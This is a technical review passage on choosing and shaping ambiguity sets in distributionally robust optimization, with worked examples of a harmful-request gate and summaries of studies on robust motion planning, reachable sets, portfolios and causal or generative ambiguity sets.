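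### Counting collisions at a fixed radius

*U-OBCA* (2026) counts collisions. Its planner parks a simulated car in a space 8.4 metres long while another object moves past, and treats the positions of the car and most of the obstacles as uncertain. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around a normal distribution, with its radius fixed at 0.001. The comparison planner, OBCA, treats all positions as exact. After each planner produced a path, the experimenters added random errors to the positions at each of 100 time steps and repeated this 1,000 times.

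| Planner | Trials with a collision | Cost of the path |
|---|---|---|
| OBCA | 98.6% | 10.3 |
| Robust, 10% risk limit | 13.0% | 10.5 |
| Robust, 1% risk limit | 2.9% | 37.2 |

With the 10 per cent limit, the robust planner follows nearly the same path as OBCA, and its total penalty, mainly for parking time, control effort and error in the final position, is only 2 per cent higher. With the 1 per cent limit, it waits until the moving object has passed, and the penalty is three and a half times as high.

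It is unclear how much of this is due to the radius. Unlike OBCA, the robust planner models the position errors and adds a Wasserstein ball around that model. The parking test did not include a planner that models the errors but sets the radius to zero, and modelling them at all may account for most of the benefit. The errors in the trials also came from the distributions the planner assumed, so this is another test without a shift.

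The results also show why a certificate and an incident rate can differ. Collisions occurred in 2.9 per cent of trials under a 1 per cent limit, but the planner may still have kept to the limit, because it applies separately to each obstacle at each time step. If a single obstacle had exactly a 1 per cent chance of a collision at each of 100 independent steps, 63 per cent of trials would include at least one collision. Anyone who wants to control collisions per journey has to set a limit for the whole journey or divide that limit among the steps.

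More caution can also lower the success rate. In a second simulation, a wheelchair had to reach the end of a narrow corridor. The robust planner succeeded in 97 per cent of runs and kept an average of 0.17 metres from the obstacles. Four other methods that allow for uncertainty kept an average of at least 0.32 metres away, but succeeded in only 82 to 84 per cent of runs. Three of these methods approximate vehicles and obstacles with ellipses, and in the parking test the approximation made them so cautious that they found no feasible path.

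### A test with changed dynamics

Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, tested what happens when a robot does not move as its planner expects. The robot follows a given path among moving obstacles, with a limit of 5 per cent on the chance of a collision at each step. The planner turns the radius into a clearance. If the Wasserstein distance is the root-mean-square distance moved, the plan has to satisfy

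average squared distance to a collision, over the closest share β of outcomes ≥ ρ²/β,

where β is the collision limit and ρ the radius. As at the gate's threshold, the worst distribution moves the closest outcomes first, and under this condition moving a share β of them into an obstacle would use up the whole radius. With a radius of 0.04 and a limit of 5 per cent, the root-mean-square clearance of those outcomes has to be at least 0.18.

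Hakobyan and colleagues ran the planner 100 times on each of four paths. They defined failure as a collision, a step at which the planner found no feasible plan, or numerical instability.

| Path | Radius | Failures, dynamics as modelled | Failures, changed dynamics | Failures, changed dynamics and adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 0.04 | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Circle | 0.02 | 0% | 86% | 0% |
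| Lissajous curve | 0.04 | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Spiral | 0.04 | 2% | 44% | 1% |

The robust planner worked well as long as the robot moved as modelled, even though the obstacles moved unpredictably. Changing the robot's dynamics caused many failures at the same radii. The circular path had the smallest ambiguity radius and the most failures, but the paths also differ in other ways, so this does not show that a larger radius would have helped.

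The adaptive controller compares the robot's predicted and actual motion many times per second and corrects for the difference. Hakobyan and colleagues cite a theorem that this correction keeps the distribution of the robot's state within a known Wasserstein distance of the planned one. The controller therefore makes the shift small enough to fit inside the ball without a larger radius. In successful runs, the average penalty for departing from the path was 7 to 20 per cent higher than with the modelled dynamics.

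The safety guarantee holds only at steps where the planner finds a feasible plan. A larger radius makes feasible plans harder to find, so beyond some point it could replace collisions with failures to find a plan. The guarantee may not fully apply at the radii in the table, because Hakobyan and colleagues started from the radius that their theory certifies and then tuned it for performance. Zero failures in 100 runs is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 3 per cent.

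### A shift budget and a margin

*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) gives a guarantee that directly relates the size of a shift to the chance of failure. The paper uses observed trajectories of a system to estimate its reachable set. This set consists of one region per time step, which should contain the system's state at that step, such as a vehicle's position and speed. A failure is a trajectory that falls outside the region for at least one time step.

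The method leaves a margin R, so that the regions should still contain a trajectory if noise or an adversary moves it by up to R. Let ε be an upper bound on the probability that a baseline trajectory would leave its region after such a move. The sample gives this bound with a chosen confidence. If the target distribution is within an average-distance Wasserstein radius μ of the baseline, then

probability of failure ≤ ε + μ/R.

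The reason is that each target trajectory can be paired with a baseline trajectory so that the average distance between them is at most μ. If a target trajectory fails, either its baseline partner was within R of failing, which has a probability of at most ε, or the two are more than R apart. As with the misfits in robust calibration, at most a share μ/R of the pairs can be that far apart. With a shift budget μ of 0.02, the failure probability can therefore exceed ε by at most 2 percentage points if the margin R is 1, but by up to 20 points if R is 0.1.

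The drawback of a wider margin is that the regions have to grow to keep ε the same. To keep the added term below 1 per cent, the margin has to be at least 100 times the average shift.

The same argument applies to the gate. At a radius of 1, 5 per cent of harmful cases score below the threshold or would if their scores fell by 1, so ε is 5 per cent and R is 1. If harmful scores change by 0.03 on average, the bound on the false-accept rate is 8 per cent. The exact worst case is about 5 per cent, so the bound is loose but usable. But if every harmful score falls by 1, μ/R is 1 and the bound exceeds 100 per cent, even though the actual rate is 5 per cent. The guarantee is most useful when the average shift is much smaller than the margin.

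Pantazis and Chong tested it on a simulated system with two state variables over 25 steps. They learned the regions from 1,000 trajectories and tested them on 3,000 from a shifted distribution, with slightly different means and about 5 per cent more spread. The Wasserstein distance was at most 0.0243. The observed failure rate stayed below the bound for all three region shapes. They do not state the margin for this test. If it was 0.03, as in their other simulation, μ/R is 0.81, and a failure rate could easily stay below a bound that high.

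### How a field experiment could measure incidents

All these results come from simulations, and only Hakobyan and Yang compare different radii. The operator of a gate in real use could measure the effect of the radius by choosing several radii in advance, for example 0, 0.5 and 1, and randomly assigning each account to one of them. Randomly assigning individual requests would be less informative, because a user could resubmit a refused request and meet a different threshold.

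Reviewers who don't know the assigned radius would check samples of accepted and refused requests, and investigators would apply one definition of an incident to all accounts. The operator would report each of the four factors separately, along with the number of good cases refused. The experiment would have to continue through a real shift, and the operator would have to estimate its size from labelled cases. Otherwise, a low incident rate could mean either that the radius worked or that no shift had occurred.

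The time needed to detect a difference in incidents depends mainly on how often accepted cases do damage. Suppose half the traffic in the example goes to a gate with radius 0 and half to one with radius 1. After the shift, the gates would have about 1.3 and 0.25 incidents a day, respectively. An experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent significance level would take about ten days. Comparing radii of 0.5 and 1 would take about six weeks. If only one accepted harmful case in 1,000 did damage, even the first comparison would take more than two and a half years, so the operator would have to compare the gates mainly by the number of harmful cases they accept.

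An operator who cannot run an experiment can use logged scores to estimate how many incidents a larger radius would have prevented. The gate with radius 0 accepts every case that the stricter gates would accept, so after an incident the operator can look up the score of the case that caused it and check whether a lower threshold would have refused it. The estimate assumes that users would have behaved the same way, and it will be too high if many of them would have tried again after a refusal.

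## How can the radius be chosen before the shift is seen?

A designer can choose the radius from past shifts or from the largest loss the system can tolerate. Baseline data alone are not enough, because they contain no information about the size of the next shift. The bound on the target loss was lowest when the radius equalled the size of the shift, but the best-known mathematical rule sets the radius by sample size.

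### Radii based on sample size

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, make the radius just large enough for the ball around the sample to contain the baseline distribution with a chosen confidence, 1 − β. If d numbers describe each case, d is above 2 and the sample of n cases is large enough, the radius is

r = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂n))^(1/d).

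The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails of the distribution, which must decay exponentially. The exponent is 1/2 for d = 1 and about the same for d = 2.

If we ignore the constants, 10,000 cases give a radius of 0.01 for d = 2 and 0.63 for d = 20. A million cases give 0.001 and 0.50. Halving the radius takes about four times as many cases in two dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty.

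Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves advise against using this radius in practice. The constants come from a proof and make the ball larger than necessary, and the formula does not depend on the observed values. The certificate also only has to exceed the loss of the chosen rule, so it can hold even when the baseline distribution lies outside the ball.

Some structured models allow much smaller radii. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the certificate is the average training loss plus the radius r times the length of the weight vector. If the inputs and weights are bounded, the gap between training loss and baseline loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n for all such classifiers at once, whatever the number of features. A radius proportional to 1/√n therefore covers the sampling error.

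For a gate that uses a single score, the problem is one-dimensional. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a radius of √(ln(2/β)/(2n)) is enough for n cases at confidence level 1 − β, by a bound that Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) use in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. At 95 per cent confidence, the radius is 0.014 for 10,000 cases and 0.0014 for a million.

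All these radii shrink to zero as the sample grows, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the robust rule then converges to the best rule for the baseline distribution. The radii therefore become too small to cover a lasting shift. If every harmful score falls permanently by 0.1, the radius is about a seventh of the shift with 10,000 harmful baseline cases and about a seventieth with a million.

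Zhou and colleagues make the same argument about forecasting models that have the wrong form. If the centre of the ball settles at distance Δ from the true distribution, the ball needs a radius of at least about Δ to contain it, however much data there is. To cover both sampling error and shift, a designer can add the sampling radius to a bound on the shift. If the sampling radius is 0.014 and the shift is at most 0.1, a ball of radius 0.114 around the sample contains the target distribution.

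### Loss and reliability in a simulated market

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also measured how the radius affects performance on new cases. They simulated a market of ten assets in which those with higher average returns were riskier. The quantity to minimise was the portfolio's average loss plus ten times its average loss in the worst 20 per cent of outcomes. They drew 200 samples at each of three sizes (30, 300 and 3,000 returns) and computed the robust portfolio for a wide range of radii.

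In Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's portfolio simulations, the loss on new returns fell as the radius grew to a critical value, and then rose. They also recorded the certificate's reliability, which is the share of samples for which the certificate was at least as high as the portfolio's true loss. Reliability never fell as the radius grew, and it rose sharply towards 100 per cent near the same critical radius. A larger radius therefore reduced the loss while the certificate still failed noticeably often, but increased the loss once the certificate almost always held. They saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not prove it.

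The pattern suggests that a designer could look for the radius at which certificates begin to hold reliably. But the new returns came from the same distribution as the samples, so the critical radius in this experiment is the one that best corrects for a small sample.

### Cross-validation

Designers who don't know the true distribution usually find that radius by holding out some of the data. The designer trains a rule at each candidate radius on, say, 80 per cent of the cases, measures its average loss on the other 20 per cent, and keeps the radius with the lowest loss. In k-fold cross-validation, the designer splits the data into k parts and repeats this k times, holding out a different part each time. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn then average the k chosen radii and retrain on all the data. With the simpler holdout method, their robust portfolios tended to have a lower loss on new returns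 than portfolios from ordinary training.

Cross-validation cannot choose a radius if the radius doesn't change the rule, as in the stock-ordering problem with an ordinary Wasserstein ball. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that the radius doesn't change the rule when the loss is equally sensitive to the inputs for every decision.

A more serious problem is that choosing the radius on held-out baseline cases gives a value near zero, as with the tabular classifiers. The gate with normally distributed scores shows how much the choice of validation data matters. Suppose 10 per cent of requests are harmful, accepting a harmful request has a loss of 9, and refusing a good one has a loss of 1. If every harmful score can fall by up to r, the best threshold is 1 − r/2.

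Suppose also that the designer has labelled cases from ten past months. Harmful scores rose by 0.1 in one month, did not change in two, and fell by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 in the other seven. The table gives the loss per 1,000 requests.

| Radius | Baseline cases | Average of the ten months | Worst month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 286 | 358 | 593 |
| 0.3 | 290 | 356 | 574 |
| 0.6 | 305 | 362 | 562 |
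| 1 | 338 | 385 | 555 |

Validation on baseline cases selects a radius of 0, using the average over past months selects 0.3, and using the worst month selects 1. The differences in the average column are small, so whether the designer prioritizes average months or bad ones matters far more than using a finer grid of radii. The large comparison of tabular classifiers similarly found that the method of choosing settings matters more than the radius itself.

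### Past periods and sites

To validate on past periods, the designer has to train on earlier months and test on later ones, because a random split puts cases from every month into both the training and test sets and so hides the shift. With data from several sites, such as hospitals or corporate customers, the designer can instead leave out each site in turn, train on the others and test on the omitted one. The designer then keeps the radius with the lowest average loss, or the lowest maximum loss, across the omitted sites.

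Both methods use past shifts in place of the unknown one, and there may be few past shifts. Ten months of data contain only ten monthly shifts, even if they cover 100,000 cases. If the next shift is equally likely to take any place when ranked with the past ten, it has a 1 in 11 chance of being larger than all of them and a 2 in 11 chance (18 per cent) of being larger than the second largest, which is 0.6 in the example. A new attack technique would make this assumption false, because the next month would not be comparable with the previous ones.

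### Counting how often the certificate held

Zhou and colleagues choose the radius by the reliability of the certificate instead of the average loss. In their simulations, they decide how much to procure before demand is known. For each candidate radius, they compute the robust decision and its certificate. They calculate the decision's average loss in each of 50 validation batches of ten cases, and count the batches in which this loss does not exceed the certificate. They keep the smallest radius for which the certificate holds in at least 90 per cent of batches. If no candidate meets this threshold, they double the largest one until a radius does.

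A gate with a fixed false-accept limit of 5 per cent has a certificate of 5 per cent at every radius. If the designer uses months as batches and has enough labels to ignore sampling error, the certificate holds in every month whose fall in scores is no larger than the radius. In the example, the method gives a radius of 0.6, which covers nine months out of ten. In general, it gives a high percentile of the past shifts.

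The resulting 90 per cent is only an estimate. If a certificate holds in 45 of 50 independent batches, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 78 to 97 per cent. Choosing the smallest radius that passes also tends to select one that passed by luck and may be too small. Small batches have the opposite effect and make the chosen radius larger, because the average of ten losses varies a lot by chance and the radius has to cover this variation too.

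In the simulations, the validation cases also came from the target distribution, so the method already had data from after the shift. A second experiment, on power cuts recorded by an electric utility in Indianapolis, used only past data. The task was to decide, each month from January 2017 to August 2024, what length of power cut to prepare for at each substation. After each month, the method compared certificates with actual losses over the preceding 12 months and adjusted a multiplier on the radius. If the certificates had held 80 per cent of the time, the multiplier rose by 1. If they had always held, it fell by only 0.11, so the method added protection much faster than it removed it.

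When the forecasting model was fitted to data from 2014 to 2016 and never updated, the ordinary Wasserstein decisions became increasingly conservative. Refitting the model every month reduced this problem, though performance still suffered when conditions changed. The methods that first used recent outcomes to correct the forecasts had lower and more stable losses over most of the period. All the robust methods used the same type of feedback to set their radius, so the experiment does not show whether this feedback is better than, for example, choosing the radius by average loss. It suggests that a designer should correct a lasting error in the forecasts where possible, because otherwise the radius has to cover it every month.

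### Predicting the radius from current conditions

A fixed radius may be too large in quiet periods and too small in turbulent ones. To address this, *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a neural network to predict the radius from current market conditions, such as recent returns and volatility. Another part of the model predicts a small set of possible returns, which forms the centre of the ball.

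The network learns from past forecast errors. If the error exceeds the predicted radius, the training loss is 0.9 times the excess. If the radius exceeds the error, the loss is 0.1 times the difference. A radius that is too small is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount, so this loss is lowest on average when the radius covers 90 per cent of errors under the given conditions. Training also penalises large radii and poor investment results.

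Guo tested the method on 20 large US shares over 515 trading days after the training and validation periods. The learned radius averaged 24.3, while a fixed radius chosen on the validation data was 35.4. The annual return was 26.3 per cent with the learned radius and 27.5 per cent with the fixed one. Losses were slightly smaller with the learned radius, both in the worst month (7.0 against 7.1 per cent) and on average across the worst 5 per cent of days (2.64 against 2.66 per cent). Without any robustness, the same type of forecasts led to a loss of about 25 per cent a year.

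These results do not show that adapting the radius to conditions helped. The learned radius averaged 22.4 on the quarter of days when it was lowest and 26.6 on the quarter when it was highest, a small difference compared with its distance from the fixed radius of 35.4. A fixed radius of 24 might have done just as well, but Guo did not test one. The learned version had a higher annualised return than the fixed one on the high-radius days (30.2 per cent against 28.5) but a lower return on the low-radius days (23.2 per cent against 26.8). With one set of shares and one test period, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

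The learned radius covered only 76 per cent of forecast errors instead of the intended 90. Guo attributes this to the penalty on large radii and to selecting the model by its investment results. The penalty can't explain much, because coverage was 75 per cent without it. Errors may also have been larger in the test period than in the training data, which is the kind of change the radius was meant to cover. Guo recommends a further conformal adjustment for anyone who needs strict coverage. But even a well-calibrated network can respond only to changes in its inputs, so a pure relation shift would not change the predicted radius.

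### Fixing the tolerable loss instead

*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) avoids choosing a radius. The designer specifies the highest tolerable average loss, y, and the method finds the smallest shift that raises the average loss to y. The stability of the system is the size of this shift, measured by KL divergence. Robust satisficing also starts from a tolerable loss but uses it to choose a rule, whereas stability measures an existing rule.

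If R is the loss on a single case, the stability equals the largest value, over all λ, of

λy − ln E[exp(λR)].

The corresponding shift multiplies each case's weight by a factor proportional to exp(λR), as the worst distribution in a KL ball does. For normally distributed losses with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result is (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

Suppose system A has an average daily loss of 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and system B has an average of 12 with a standard deviation of 3. If the highest tolerable average is 18, the stability of A is 64/50 = 1.28 and that of B is 36/18 = 2, so B is safer even though its average loss is higher today. If the highest tolerable average is 13, the stabilities are 0.18 and 0.06, so A is safer. The two are equally stable when the highest tolerable average is 15.

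A gate's stability comes from the same curve as its robust threshold, but the owner starts with a tolerable false-accept rate and finds the radius at which the worst case reaches it. With a baseline false-accept rate of 1 per cent, a KL radius of 0.041 allowed a worst case of 5 per cent, so the gate's stability at a tolerable rate of 5 per cent is 0.041. The owner still has to judge whether a shift of that size is likely, but does not need to defend 0.041 as a forecast of the next shift.

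Namkoong and colleagues compared three ways of scheduling jobs on a single server, where the cost of a job rises with the square of the time it spends in the system. They set the tolerable cost to about twice the average cost of a neural network trained on the same simulation.

| Scheduling rule | Average cost | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,862 | 0.157 |
| Index rule based on current cost and service speed | 1,929 | 0.212 |
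| First come, first served | 2,346 | 0.039 |

The network had the lowest average cost, but the index rule was more stable, and its advantage grew as they raised the tolerable cost. They then simulated changes such as slower service and sudden increases in arrivals, and report that the most stable systems kept performing well.

Stability is hard to estimate when the tolerable loss is far above today's average, because it then depends on a few extreme cases. If the tolerable loss is higher than any loss in the sample, no reweighting of the sample can raise the average loss that far, so the estimate is infinite. Namkoong and colleagues prove that for losses with exponential tails, the error of any estimator can shrink more slowly than 1/√n when the tolerable loss is high.

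The KL version also leaves out shifts that move cases. To include them, the designer can let a shift both reweight and move cases, with a penalty for each, and look for the combination with the lowest total penalty. Suppose a gate accepts 1 per cent of harmful cases, another 9 per cent score 0.2 above its threshold, and the rest are far away. The penalty is the KL divergence plus 5 times the average distance moved. Raising the false-accept rate to 5 per cent has a penalty of 0.041 by reweighting alone, or 5 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.040 by moving 4 per cent of cases by 0.2. The lowest total penalty is 0.033, reached by reweighting until the rate is 2.7 per cent and then moving another 2.3 per cent of cases across the threshold.

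The gate is therefore closer to failure than it appears when either kind of shift is considered alone. But this result depends on the factor of 5, which the designer has to choose. A higher factor suits a gate whose users rarely change their wording, and a lower one suits a gate facing determined attackers.

### A procedure for the owner of a gate

The owner of a gate can combine these methods in one chart. The owner first measures past shifts in the same unit as the radius, such as the fall in the average score of harmful cases in each month or at each site. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a month has 100 labelled harmful cases, the measured average has a standard error of 0.1, so falls smaller than about 0.2 could easily be sampling noise.

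Second, the owner chooses a grid of radii and computes two curves. One is the share of good cases that the gate would accept if the owner reset its threshold for each radius. The other is the certified false-accept rate of the gate at its present threshold. The owner then marks the past shifts on the horizontal axis. The table shows the result for the gate with normal scores, using a false-accept limit of 5 per cent and the ten past months from the earlier example.

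| Radius | Good cases accepted after resetting the threshold | Certified false-accept rate of the present gate | Past months covered, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 5% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 7% | 6 |
| 0.4 | 48% | 11% | 8 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 15% | 9 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 20% | 9 |
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 10 |

The third step is to decide when the gate stops being useful. If reviewers can handle at most 60 per cent of good cases, the gate must accept at least the other 40 per cent, which limits the radius to about 0.61. Someone other than the person who tunes the gate should set this minimum before seeing the chart. Otherwise, whoever sets it may be tempted to lower it until their preferred radius fits.

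In this example, the owner can choose a radius of 0.6 and state that the gate keeps false accepts within 5 per cent as long as harmful scores fall by no more than 0.6. In the worst past month, they fell further. If that happened again, the gate would accept about 11 per cent of harmful cases, and a radius large enough to prevent this would send 74 per cent of the good cases to reviewers. The owner therefore needs a separate plan for such a month, for example stopping automatic acceptance when a sample of labelled cases shows a fall of more than 0.6.

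## Can a better-shaped ambiguity set do what a larger one cannot?

A better-shaped ambiguity set can cover a large shift and still let the rule accept most good cases, but only if the designer knows something about how the inputs will change. Increasing the radius requires no such knowledge, but it makes the rule refuse many more good cases. Several shaped sets have reduced errors in their designers' own tests. If the relation between inputs and answers changes, however, adding a missing variable or some labelled target cases may help more than any ambiguity set.

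### A shift in one feature out of two

Suppose a gate measures two features of each request, x₁ from its wording and x₂ from the sending account's history. The features are independent, and both follow N(0, 1) for good requests and N(2, 1) for harmful ones. The gate accepts a request if a weighted sum of the features is below a threshold, and its false-accept rate may not exceed 5 per cent. If the distributions don't shift, the best weights are equal and the gate accepts 88 per cent of good requests.

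Attackers in this example can reword their requests but cannot change an account's history. The ∞-Wasserstein ball nevertheless allows every harmful request to move by up to r in any direction. With weights scaled so that the sum has a standard deviation of 1, the average harmful request scores √8, or 2.83, above the average good one. The worst shift in the ball reduces this gap by r.

If only x₁ may fall, the worst shift moves the harmful average from (2, 2) to (2 − r, 2). For any r up to 2, the best weights for that position leave a gap of √((2 − r)² + 4). In both cases, the share of good requests accepted is Φ(gap − 1.645).

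| Radius | Good requests accepted, full ball | Good requests accepted, only wording shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 57% | 72% |
| 2 | 21% | 64% |
| 3 | 3% | 64% |

At a radius of 2, the restricted gate uses only account history, so larger changes in wording cannot affect it. For the gate built from the full ball, the threshold must keep falling as the radius grows, because the ball also contains equally large changes in account history that no attacker can make.

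The restriction is dangerous if the designer gets it wrong. Suppose attackers start buying old accounts, so x₂ falls by 2 while the wording stays the same. The gate that ignores wording then accepts 64 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 41 per cent for the ordinary gate and about 1 per cent for the gate built from the full ball of radius 2.

### Letting only chosen variables shift

Designers can restrict divergence balls in the same way. For example, the KL divergence between two distributions of patients is the divergence between their age distributions plus the average divergence between their distributions of everything else at a given age. In an unrestricted ball, the worst distribution can differ by the whole radius in either part. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) intersects a divergence ball with the shifts that a causal diagram allows. A domain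 expert marks in the diagram what may differ between environments, such as countries' age distributions, and the rest of the process stays fixed.

A looser restriction lets all the inputs shift but keeps the relation between input and answer fixed. This gives some protection against wrong labels. In the earlier example with 5 per cent wrong labels, giving individual cases up to five times their original weight could raise that share to 25 per cent. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the inputs, reweighting by input alone leaves their share at 5 per cent, because a wrongly labelled case gains weight only together with the correctly labelled cases that resemble it. Most inputs in real data occur only once, so the method has to pool similar ones.

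Namkoong tested how much the choice of variables matters in two case studies. The first task was to predict income, with people under 25 as the baseline and older people as the target. Namkoong first allowed shifts only in the variable that differed most between age groups, then in the top two, and so on, and measured accuracy in the worst age group. The second case study was the earlier example of public insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana, where the ambiguity set could include shifts in the answer as well as in some of the inputs. Namkoong plots the results of both without stating figures and concludes that performance "varies a lot over variables selected".

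Both case studies use census data, and the move from Nebraska to Louisiana is a real shift. But the choice of variables came from comparing the baseline with the target, which a designer normally cannot do in advance. A designer with labelled cases from Louisiana could also have trained an ordinary classifier on them. The robust models were all support vector machines, an older type of classifier, so even with the best choice of variables they might do worse than a well-tuned tree ensemble. In the large comparison of tabular classifiers, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

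### Intersecting two balls

Additional data can also narrow the set. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, build one Wasserstein ball around the training sample and another around an auxiliary data set, which may be synthetic or come from another period, region or group of people. The ambiguity set contains only the distributions that lie in both balls.

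Suppose the auxiliary distribution is the same as the baseline except that x₁ is lower by 1 in every case. If the ambiguity set contains only distributions within 1 of the baseline and within 0.5 of the auxiliary distribution, it still includes a fall of 1 in x₁. But the average of x₂ can change by at most 0.48, compared with 1 for the baseline ball alone.

The designer has to know roughly how far the true distribution is from the auxiliary one. If the second radius is too small, the intersection may exclude the true distribution, or be empty. Selvi and colleagues choose both radii by cross-validation in their experiments. If the auxiliary data don't help, cross-validation can select a second radius so large that the extra ball has no effect.

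They tested logistic regression on ten standard data sets, using 15 per cent of the cases for training, 40 per cent for testing and the other 45 per cent to fit a generator of synthetic auxiliary cases. A simulated attacker altered each test input slightly. In a separate test, the classifier had to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and the auxiliary data were digits written by high-school students. The first column of results below gives the average error over the ten data sets.

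| Training method | Ten data sets, small attack | Handwritten digits, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.2% | 1.55% |
| Adversarial training on a mix of both data sets | 19.3% | 1.19% |
| One Wasserstein ball | 17.8% | 0.64% |
| Two intersected balls | 16.3% | 0.53% |

The intersection had the lowest error on every data set, but a single ball gave most of the improvement over ordinary training. Apart from the attacks, these tests contain no shift, because the training and test cases come from the same data sets. They mainly show that auxiliary data can make up for a small sample.

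The tuning was also unequal. Selvi and colleagues tried 33 combinations of settings for the single ball and up to 363 for the intersection, while ordinary logistic regression had no settings to tune. A Wasserstein radius acts as a penalty on large weights, so ordinary training with a tuned penalty would have been a fairer comparison. A designer who expects a shift also cannot use cross-validation on baseline cases to check whether the auxiliary data resemble the target.

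### Using known facts about the target

Sometimes a designer has no cases from the target population but knows a few facts about it. In *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021) use such facts to move the centre of the ambiguity set. In one example, a heart-disease study includes too many elderly men, but the designer knows that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. The method picks the distribution with the lowest KL divergence from the baseline among those that agree with the known facts. It then places a small divergence ball around this distribution to allow for sampling error.

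Suppose a third of the patients in the study are 35 years old and two thirds are 65, for an average age of 55. The closest distribution with an average of at most 45 doubles the weight of the younger patients, halves that of the older ones and changes nothing else. If a classifier's error rate is 16 per cent for younger patients and 7 per cent for older ones, this raises its average error from 10 to 13 per cent. A KL ball around the baseline must have a radius of 0.23 to include the same change, and the worst-case error in that ball is about 35 per cent.

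The ball around the new centre can be much smaller. If the data can take only ten values and there are 10,000 cases, a radius of about 0.01 is enough for the certificate to hold with 95 per cent confidence. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, no other method with the same kind of guarantee gives a lower certificate.

This guarantee applies to the reweighted distribution, which may differ from the real target. If the general population also has a different diet, correcting for age won't be enough. The method can in principle reproduce any target that contains no new kinds of case, but we would need so many facts about the target that we would already know it. Sutter and colleagues call learning under an arbitrary, unknown shift "hopeless" in general.

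They report that the method outperformed existing approaches at training classifiers on systematically biased samples and at estimating the cost of a new decision policy from records of an old one. Both applications suit the method because the designer has partial knowledge of the bias in the first and knows how the policies differ in the second. The designer could use the same knowledge to reweight the cases for ordinary training, so only improvement beyond what reweighting achieves can be attributed to the ball.

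### Learning the set from causal structure

A causal model can limit the ambiguity set to changes that the process behind the data could produce. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing methods that learn these changes from past variation. One of them, anchor regression, uses a variable that affects the others from outside, and protects against shifts in the directions in which this variable has moved them. Its parameter γ serves as the radius. If past shifts in x₁ had a root-mean-square size of 0.5 and x₂ never moved, γ = 16 covers shifts in x₁ of size 2 by the same measure, but still none in x₂.

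The other method, DRIG, uses data from several environments, such as experiments under different conditions. It minimises the error in a reference environment plus γ times the average excess error in the others. Like anchor regression, it cannot learn a direction in which the observed environments do not differ.

Yang and colleagues propose a method that needs only one environment. They assume that the numerical answer equals a causal function of the inputs plus noise that does not depend on the function's value. The causal function's average squared error is then the same for high and low predictions, and the method penalises predictors whose error differs between the two. Suppose a predictor has an average squared error of 1 for low predictions and 3 for high ones, and both are equally common. Its overall error is 2, but it would rise to 2.8 if 90 per cent of predictions became high. A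 predictor with an error of 2.2 at both levels would stay at 2.2.

Combining this penalty with DRIG gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings on data from experiments that perturbed genes in human cells. The shifts were real, but they were deliberate interventions of the kind the causal theory describes. The combination used several observed environments, so this result does not show how well the method works with only one.

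The evidence from ordinary tabular data is less encouraging. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) reports that using causal techniques to improve predictions in new domains was infeasible on the many tabular data sets it covers. It argues that such data are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions, and that proponents need to provide real benchmarks on which the techniques succeed.

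### Learning the set with a generative model

Generative models offer another way to exclude implausible shifts. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic cases. They adjust it to generate cases on which the predictor does badly, while keeping the diffusion model's training loss on the baseline data below a limit. This limit replaces the radius. Unlike an ordinary KL ball, it allows new cases, but it keeps the generated distribution close to the patterns in the data.

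They tested the method on a renewable-energy prediction task, using electricity data from other regions and years. The table gives the mean squared error on some of the test sets and the average over all the test sets.

| Test data | Wasserstein distance | Ordinary training | KL-DRO | Wasserstein DRO | Diffusion set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California, 2022 | 0.024 | 0.0183 | 0.0086 | 0.0073 | 0.0047 |
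| Great Britain, 2021 | 0.136 | 0.0340 | 0.0181 | 0.0229 | 0.0094 |
| Queensland, 2021 | 0.305 | 0.0696 | 0.0377 | 0.0574 | 0.0186 |
| Average over all test sets | | 0.0450 | 0.0288 | 0.0342 | 0.0163 |

This is some of the best evidence for a shaped set, because the shifts are real and the comparison includes ordinary balls. The shaped set's average error was 43 per cent lower than with KL-DRO and 64 per cent lower than with ordinary training. But the ordinary model had more than twice the error of KL-DRO even on the Northern Californian data, which had hardly shifted. Part of the improvement may therefore come from less overfitting, and stronger regularisation might have helped the ordinary model too.

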